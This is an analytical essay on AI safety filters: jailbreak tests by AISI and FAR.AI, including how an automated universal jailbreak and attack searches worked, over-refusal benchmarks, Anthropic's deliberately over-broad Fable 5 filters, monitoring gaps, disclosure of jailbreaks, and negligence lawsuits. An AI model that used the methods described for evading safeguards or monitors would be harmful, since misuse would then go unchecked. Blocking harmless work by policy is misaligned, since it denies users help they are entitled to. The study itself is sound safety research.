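The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Companies cooperate with its attacks on their safeguards but do not choose what counts as success. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

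AISI measures a filter's strength by how long an expert needs to defeat it. It compared two unnamed systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The older one took ten minutes to defeat because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

This is good evidence that filters can improve quickly, but it covers only one pair of systems, tested on one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's red team, reports a similar contrast within a single model, which took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer that advertises its results on biology may have done little about fraud or hacking.

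AISI also found that more capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. Models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute believes the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. If so, a weak filter usually reflects a business decision, which judges in negligence cases are used to examining.

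The institute's figures on expert time don't measure how often the systems refuse harmless users. The system that took experts seven hours to break might also have refused many more questions from biologists.

Such figures can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and the filter that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's filter. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its own bounty programme.

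AISI cautions that it spent months developing the attack, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. It also used accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after repeated flags. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. By Anthropic's method of counting, one success in that many attempts is a rate of 0.0015 per thousand, lower than the rate for Anthropic's best system. Yet the attacker would still have a working universal jailbreak. Success rates per attempt are therefore a better measure of protection against human attackers, who tire, than against automated ones.

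No earlier test could have predicted this attack, because nobody had yet built it. The exemption from bans also matters for judging care, because even if an attacker can beat a filter that checks one exchange at a time, a company that watches for suspicious patterns across an account could still stop them. AISI recommends that kind of monitoring.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Developers' own tests rarely allow comparisons between companies, because each company chooses its own questions, attackers and pass mark. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gave four companies' flagship models the same test. They did the work for FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit.

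The test used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half were more obviously harmful. The attacks were 1,500 combinations of 67 known techniques, most of which the team had adapted from public sources. Software generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

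Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down:

1. Each attack faced 8 goals in an area and advanced if it worked on at least half.
2. It then faced 24 different goals and again had to work on half.
3. Finally it faced all 72 goals in the area. If it worked on at least 75% of them, the team called it a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
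|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

These results date from June and July 2026. They are strong evidence that the four companies' safeguards differed greatly, since the attacks were identical and the gap is very large. The exact prices are much less certain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, reports that $24 was enough to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. An alternative calculation in the technical report gives $206, after allowing for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack works. Both calculations rank the models in the same order. All the prices assume that the attacker already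 has FAR.AI's tools.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, so it calculated the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend to find one with the same kind of search, if one exists. If it had tried twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same lower limit for biology, where random search found nothing against them either.

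The grading probably makes all four models look somewhat safer than they are. Software decided whether each attack had worked, and people checked 600 of its verdicts. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69%, below the 75% needed. The checkers could measure the miss rate only on Grok and Gemini models, because their samples from Anthropic and OpenAI models contained no successful attacks.

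Test results depend as much on the definition of success as on the grading. Anthropic could say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its production filter because no attack got the model to answer all eight of its questions. The one high-risk attack got answers to six or seven, or 75% to 88%. A similar success rate on FAR.AI's larger set of goals would have counted as universal. When a developer tells a court that testers found no universal jailbreak, the court needs to know how many questions an attack had to get the model to answer to count as one.

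FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a target's responses, because running them across so many goals would have required too many resources. AISI's automated attack is adaptive, so a model can top the leaderboard and still be vulnerable to it. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

The format of a conversation can change the results. *proprietary problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. For eight models, the attackers' success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two formats. Most of the large changes it describes favoured the attacker, but attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in the longer conversations. Turning on the reasoning mode of one Grok model went with a drop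 of almost 45 points in the attackers' success rate. A test report that omits such settings may describe a version of the product that most customers never use.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that FAR.AI had also helped test earlier versions of Anthropic's filter. This may have given Anthropic some practice against the kinds of attack on the leaderboard. Regulators comparing companies would want to know this, although it does not make the result wrong.

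### A minimum built from existing defences

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers help with cyberattacks and with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help in these areas.

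The standard specifies which attacks a model should withstand and lets the developer choose the defences. Timm and colleagues recommend several, including separate filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Companies have already described such methods publicly and use them in products.

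The standard is a minimum. It covers only known and accessible attacks, so a model that passes may still be insecure. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors' products withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Whether a court would treat competitors' practice as the legal standard is a separate question.

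The standard is achievable, despite the usual objection that regulators are demanding the impossible. Two of the four models withstood every attack in the test, as had their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Timm and colleagues say the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A new company might reasonably need time to catch up, and Article 17 of the EU copyright directive similarly sets lighter duties for young platforms. Google and SpaceXAI would find it harder to argue that they need more time.

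A more serious problem is that the standard addresses harmful requests that get through, but the recommended layers of defence can also block harmless ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested individual layers on 100 harmless prompts that matched harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. Adding either a separate filter model or a probe raised that to 26%, and adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39%. A regulator that adopted only FAR.AI's half of the test would encourage developers to add layers without counting the harmless requests they block.

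### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A model that refused every question would rank first on FAR.AI's leaderboard. To catch such models, some benchmarks also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark from a company that supplies AI training data, measures both errors. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Three language models judge how much usable harmful information an answer contains, which gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Another model counts refusals of the harmless prompts. These are some of the results for older models:

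| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are at opposite extremes of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. But Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as o3-mini and was no safer. Claude 4 Opus was safer than both Haiku and o3-mini and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. A developer could defend a choice between safety and usefulness, but would find it much harder to defend a product that does worse on both than an available alternative.

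*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of a careful developer, although any single filter still has to trade refusing harmless requests against allowing harmful ones.

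The measured rate of mistaken refusals depends strongly on which harmless prompts are tested. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions in science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, their refusal rates were about 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's. A developer could report the first result and omit the second without saying anything false.

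Even a good result on XSTest may not carry over to other harmless requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examined probes of the general kind that Anthropic uses. The probes blocked few harmless requests on one benchmark, but with thresholds set on other data, the main probes blocked most legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. In production, the second check should correct some of these mistakes.

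*Fortress* has a gap in how it scores separate safety filters. If a company's filter blocks a harmful prompt before the model sees it, Scale AI records no harm, but if the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI does not count it as a refusal. A company could therefore improve its scores by moving refusals from the model to a separate filter, even if users received the same number of wrong blocks.

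Other researchers have avoided this gap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused it, because the difference does not matter to the user. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran 7,664 benchmark prompts through six models and logged the filters' blocks separately from the models' refusals. With separate counts, a developer can also tell whether it needs to adjust the filter or retrain the model.

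## AI safety filters in everyday use

Unlike testers, developers watching live traffic do not know which requests are harmful. The public evidence on filters in daily use is therefore patchy. It consists of a few figures that companies choose to release, user complaints, and accounts of failures. Much of it concerns Anthropic, and it may not apply to companies that disclose less.

### Blocking biology on purpose

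Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 came with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a filter fires, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users each time it happens.

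The biology filter on Anthropic's Fable was extremely broad. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the filter rerouted the question to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.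 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research.

The cybersecurity filter has a similar "safety margin", a band of requests that Anthropic blocks although it thinks they are probably harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. The filter should block all of it.
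- **High-risk dual use:** breaking into systems and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which professional testers also do. The filter should block this until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as a margin.
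- **Benign:** debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware. Any block here is a false positive.

Many of Fable 5's wrong blocks were therefore a policy choice. A court would have to decide whether that choice was reasonable, rather than whether the software malfunctioned. Anthropic could point out that a fallback still gives the user an answer, so each block does less harm than a flat refusal. That argument would be weaker in the virologist's case, because she needs the abilities that the older model lacks.

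### What a blocked user learns

Security researchers were already complaining in early April 2026, two months before Fable 5's release, as Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity protections for Claude. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the filter also reacted to earlier messages, so after one block even a simple follow-up could fail and the researcher would have to start the session again.

A safety filter blocked a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) who was analysing a worm that attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The writer wanted to know which files the worm searched and where it sent what it stole. Under the list Anthropic later published for Fable 5, this work counts as malware analysis, and blocking it is a mistake.

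Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces the message a blocked user saw. It named the general subject ("violative cyber content") and the policy, linked to a form for wider access, and suggested editing the last message, starting a new session or switching to an older model. It did not identify what had triggered the filter. It also offered no way to contest that block, so a user with a one-off harmless question could only reword it or go elsewhere.

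Fable 5 originally had one hidden safeguard, which made the system's help less effective if a user seemed to be developing a frontier language model. Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Users cannot complain about a block that they mistake for a bad answer, so hidden safeguards also deprive developers of complaints that might reveal errors.

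People who already have wider access get more recourse when a filter blocks them. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) told one such user by e-mail that they could report a suspected false positive through a special form, and that a team would "review the specific block". This is the closest thing in Anthropic's system to YouTube's dispute procedure, but only users who have passed a kind of background check can use it.

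### Applying for wider access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the filters on several models for security professionals. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its three tiers as of October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
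| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations only | None |

An individual applies online with a paid account, a description of the work and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and attests that it has certain security controls. For the second tier, a testing firm also needs proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or credit for a published vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the third tier. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

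Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also warns that some requests from approved users will still be wrongly blocked. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, which may rule out firms with confidential clients.

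Some legitimate users have had trouble even applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the Cursor forum, a developer of security software reported that most prompts failed. Cursor is a coding tool that offers Claude models, and Anthropic told the developer to apply through it, but Cursor had no application form yet. Anthropic's programme has since added an application route for other companies' platforms.

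Helton got approval a few days after applying. He was still not supposed to write ransomware, but the remaining controls seemed to him "more of a suggestion" than a hard barrier. If he is right, the identity check provides much of the protection in these tiers, and a stolen or dishonestly obtained account would be valuable.

Biologists can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other developers, including OpenAI, have similar programmes. Liu enrolled in both Anthropic's cybersecurity programme and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and compares them in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

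These programmes add information about who is asking, which a filter cannot get from the text of a request. They do less for hobbyists, students and people without papers, who are also the least likely to complain effectively.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not the number of disputed blocks. The latest figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones from earlier editions of that report and from *Platform Security* (2025), also by Anthropic. No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who have lost their accounts, repeats the appeal figures for late 2025.

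| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or banned different kinds of people. The totals are not detailed enough to tell which, because they cover every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not separate out the bans that began with a safety filter.

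The number of wrongful bans is just as uncertain. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans. If wrongful bans were as common among people who never appealed as among those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the true number could still be higher, because reviewers can wrongly reject appeals.

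These figures are not comparable with YouTube's. The risk of a copyright strike discourages weak appeals on YouTube, whereas a spammer who has already lost an account risks nothing by appealing.

A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, which suggests but does not promise that a person will review it. The company sets no deadline and warns that replies are slower than normal. Users who think a warning was mistaken can e-mail the team. By contrast, Germany sets a one-week limit for copyright complaints, even those about a single blocked video clip.

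### How a developer finds its misses

When Anthropic introduced its weapons filters in May 2025, it listed several ways of learning about failures. It paid outsiders for universal jailbreaks, and it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. It also monitors conversations after they happen, using automated systems and human review.

In the newest of these monitors, the model assesses its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes how the system adds a short instruction after each answer. Claude then reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

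On Fable 5, the tool flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, which would be far too high for a filter that blocks people but is more acceptable in a tool that sorts cases for a closer look.

Zhang and colleagues' 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations that Anthropic catches. A conversation that both systems missed would not appear in it. A jailbreak that works on the model may also distort the model's assessment. Even so, since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

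Anthropic also failed to notice for almost a year, from May 2025 to April 2026, that its biological weapons filters were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

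Anthropic later ran another model over every message people had sent through the platforms. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming.

The low number is reassuring about the outcome, although it depends on a model's judgement. Even so, the failure is more troubling for a standard of care than a clever jailbreak would be, because it required no new attack and a routine check that the filter was running on every channel would have found it. The published jailbreak tests would all have missed it because testers attack the product that customers use.

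### An outside report and a government order

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company took the model offline three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

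Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It found that weaker models, including its competitors', could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other companies can check it. The new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so fixing a miss that Anthropic thought unimportant inconveniences lawful users. Anthropic made the change under pressure from a government that had no agreed way of judging how serious the miss was.

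Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than existing tools do, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

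### Why jailbreak reports go unanswered

Most researchers can't get attention as easily as Amazon could. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describe the obstacles from experience. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. Members sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, in Anthropic's case even after it has fixed the problem. As a result, they may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have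 a reason to play down embarrassing findings.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, arguing that such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

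Researchers may break a developer's rules just by looking for jailbreaks. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but it is unclear whether those promises cover jailbreaks.

The article claims that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to report weapons jailbreaks, which seems too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Anthropic also opened a channel for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks that requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they and Anthropic have agreed on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise that channel but note that it appeared only after the government intervened.

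They want developers to publish their grading criteria, keep reporting channels open all year and keep only dangerous details secret. Later, an independent body would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and allow a fixed period for repairs before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. The precedent is encouraging, though retraining a filter can create new errors elsewhere, while a software patch usually fixes a single flaw.

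### A notice without a deadline

A company can learn of a specific failure from a jailbreak report, much as it can from a copyright notice. A host that receives a valid copyright notice must remove the material promptly or lose its safe harbour, but a developer that receives a jailbreak report has no comparable deadline for repairing its filter. New incident-reporting statutes set deadlines for informing officials about certain serious events, which is a separate duty from repairing the filter.

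The two systems also create opposite incentives. Processing notices protects a host but may put an AI developer at risk, because the developer's record of a known jailbreak could help a later victim prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of this liability explains some of the silence, although they cannot show that it explains SpaceXAI's. If courts gave companies credit for prompt repairs and did not excuse them for leaving notices unread, the incentive to ignore notices would largely disappear.

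Copying the copyright deadline directly would cause problems, because a hasty change to a filter affects everyone who uses the model, whereas removing a video affects only its uploader. Nearly a third of the takedown requests that Urban and colleagues examined were questionable, and a duty to act on every jailbreak report would attract weak reports too. A deadline for acknowledging and grading each report would be easier to justify, with shorter repair deadlines for more severe jailbreaks.

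### Anthropic holds back its next models

In June, Anthropic released a powerful model behind a filter it knew to be too broad. By November, it had decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the pause and other steps the company had already taken, and proposes new laws for AI developers.

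Some coverage confused the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The release pause has no set end date and lasts until the filters improve. Neither decision affects the models already on sale.

The pause is unusually useful evidence because it was costly and specifically concerned filters. Anthropic's filters were among the strongest in FAR.AI's tests, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the company still judged them inadequate for its next model. A filter that is adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, even if its error rates stay the same, because each miss can do more harm. The decision also shows that a developer with an imperfect filter can withhold the model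 as well as adjust the filter's threshold, and a court could ask why a competitor in the same position did not withhold its own.

Amodei's statement is weaker evidence about how good a filter should be. He gives no figure for the standard or for how far the filters fell short, and he does not say whether the problem was missed attacks, wrong blocks or both. His statement is also not an admission that the filters on current models are inadequate. Anthropic was campaigning for legislation at the time, so it had a political reason to be seen holding back, though that doesn't make the delay less real. Mowshowitz, a largely sympathetic critic of the proposals, regards even Anthropic's best practices as "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

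### The numbers that are missing

Anthropic must have had some internal measure to conclude that its filters fell short. The public has very little to compare it with. Even the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported mixes right flags with wrong ones. No developer regularly publishes the following:

- the share of harmful requests in live use that its filters miss, estimated by checking conversations that nothing had flagged
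- the share of harmless requests that it blocks, broken down by profession or subject
- the number of users who contest a single block, and how many of them were right
- the number of account bans that began with a safety filter, and how many it reversed
- the number of jailbreak reports it receives, their severity, and the time it takes to answer and repair each one
- the share of applications for wider access that it rejects

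Developers have a fair reason to keep some data on their filters private, since a detailed account of misses could help attackers find weaknesses. That reason does not apply to response times or the number of appeals and reversals. YouTube has for years published figures on claims, disputes and appeals at each stage.

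## Lawsuits over AI safeguards and the meaning of reasonable care

Developers publish little about how their filters perform in daily use, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal records. Many of the American cases so far concern people who killed themselves or others after long conversations with a chatbot. In the leading cases, judges have ruled only on preliminary questions, but the filings show what plaintiffs treat as fault and how developers defend themselves. Courts will probably decide how good a filter must be by relying on much older negligence cases about barges and tugboats.

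### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October she sued the company that runs the app, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claims. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

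Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She held that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, and that they were in a position to control that risk. On this reasoning, a developer that releases a chatbot with known risks owes its users a duty of care, and the remaining dispute is over what that care requires.

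Garcia had also sued under strict products liability, which applies only to products. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A weak safety filter is harder to classify, because it is part of the app but its only function is to screen words. Plaintiffs will call it a defective part, and developers will answer that the plaintiffs are really objecting to what the chatbot said.

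The companies also relied on the constitutional protection of free speech. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises that qualification. The free-speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analysed the issue only cursorily, although the same constitutional rule has barred similar claims against other media for decades. If a higher court agreed with FIRE, many American claims over harmful conversations would fail, however careless the developer had been.

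No higher court has considered the question in this case. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the 377 flags

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* mainly alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides ChatGPT is not a product, they can still try to prove negligence.

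According to the summary in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence. The complaint says that OpenAI never stopped the conversations, although it could have ended them, directed Adam to help or sent them to a human reviewer. If this is true, a better detection threshold would have made no difference, because the system had already flagged the danger and OpenAI didn't act on it.

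OpenAI can defend itself in part by pointing out that suicidal messages are rare. Even with a good detector, about half the flags might be wrong, so a company could reasonably decline to act on one. Hundreds of flags on the same account are much stronger evidence. They could still all be wrong for the same reason, for instance if the user were writing a novel about suicide, but a human reviewer could probably have found that out in a few minutes.

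In their complaint, the Raines also contrast how OpenAI handles self-harm and copyright. They allege that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for song lyrics or film scripts but kept talking to Adam about suicide (PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*). They claim OpenAI had the technology and chose not to use it (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

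This is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that a refusal was the right response. A user who can't get song lyrics loses very little, whereas a suicidal teenager may be worse off if the chatbot suddenly stops responding. The Raines' case would be stronger if it rested on the human review that OpenAI allegedly left out.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also said that he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission and for self-harm (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*).

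Both sides can use the hundred referrals, which suggest that the system responded as designed but also that it repeatedly detected a continuing danger without changing its approach. The argument that the user broke the rules seems weaker. Developers install filters because they expect some users to break the rules, so a violation alone can hardly excuse a filter's failure, though a jury may consider it when dividing the blame.

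### A lyrics filter backed by a court order

Courts have already dealt with one kind of chatbot filter, and it protects song lyrics. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced the words of their songs. They asked for an order to stop this while the case continued. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that settled that part of the dispute:

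- Anthropic keeps the guardrails it already has against reproducing lyrics and applies them to new models.
- If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing, and it must investigate promptly.
- Anthropic must then explain when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not.

The agreement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or require the filter to catch every lyric. It requires both maintaining the filter and answering reports of its failures, whereas researchers who report jailbreaks mostly can't count on an answer. But it sets no deadline in days, and it doesn't help critics when the filter blocks their lawful quotations.

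Anthropic did not admit liability, and Lee did not decide whether the guardrails were good enough. The publishers had the money and motive to keep testing the guardrails. People who might someday be injured with a jailbroken chatbot's help cannot do this themselves, so a similar agreement to protect them would need a regulator or an independent tester to do the testing.

### Twelve cases before one judge

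San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI in February 2026, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The order also paused the twelve cases until a judge took them over.

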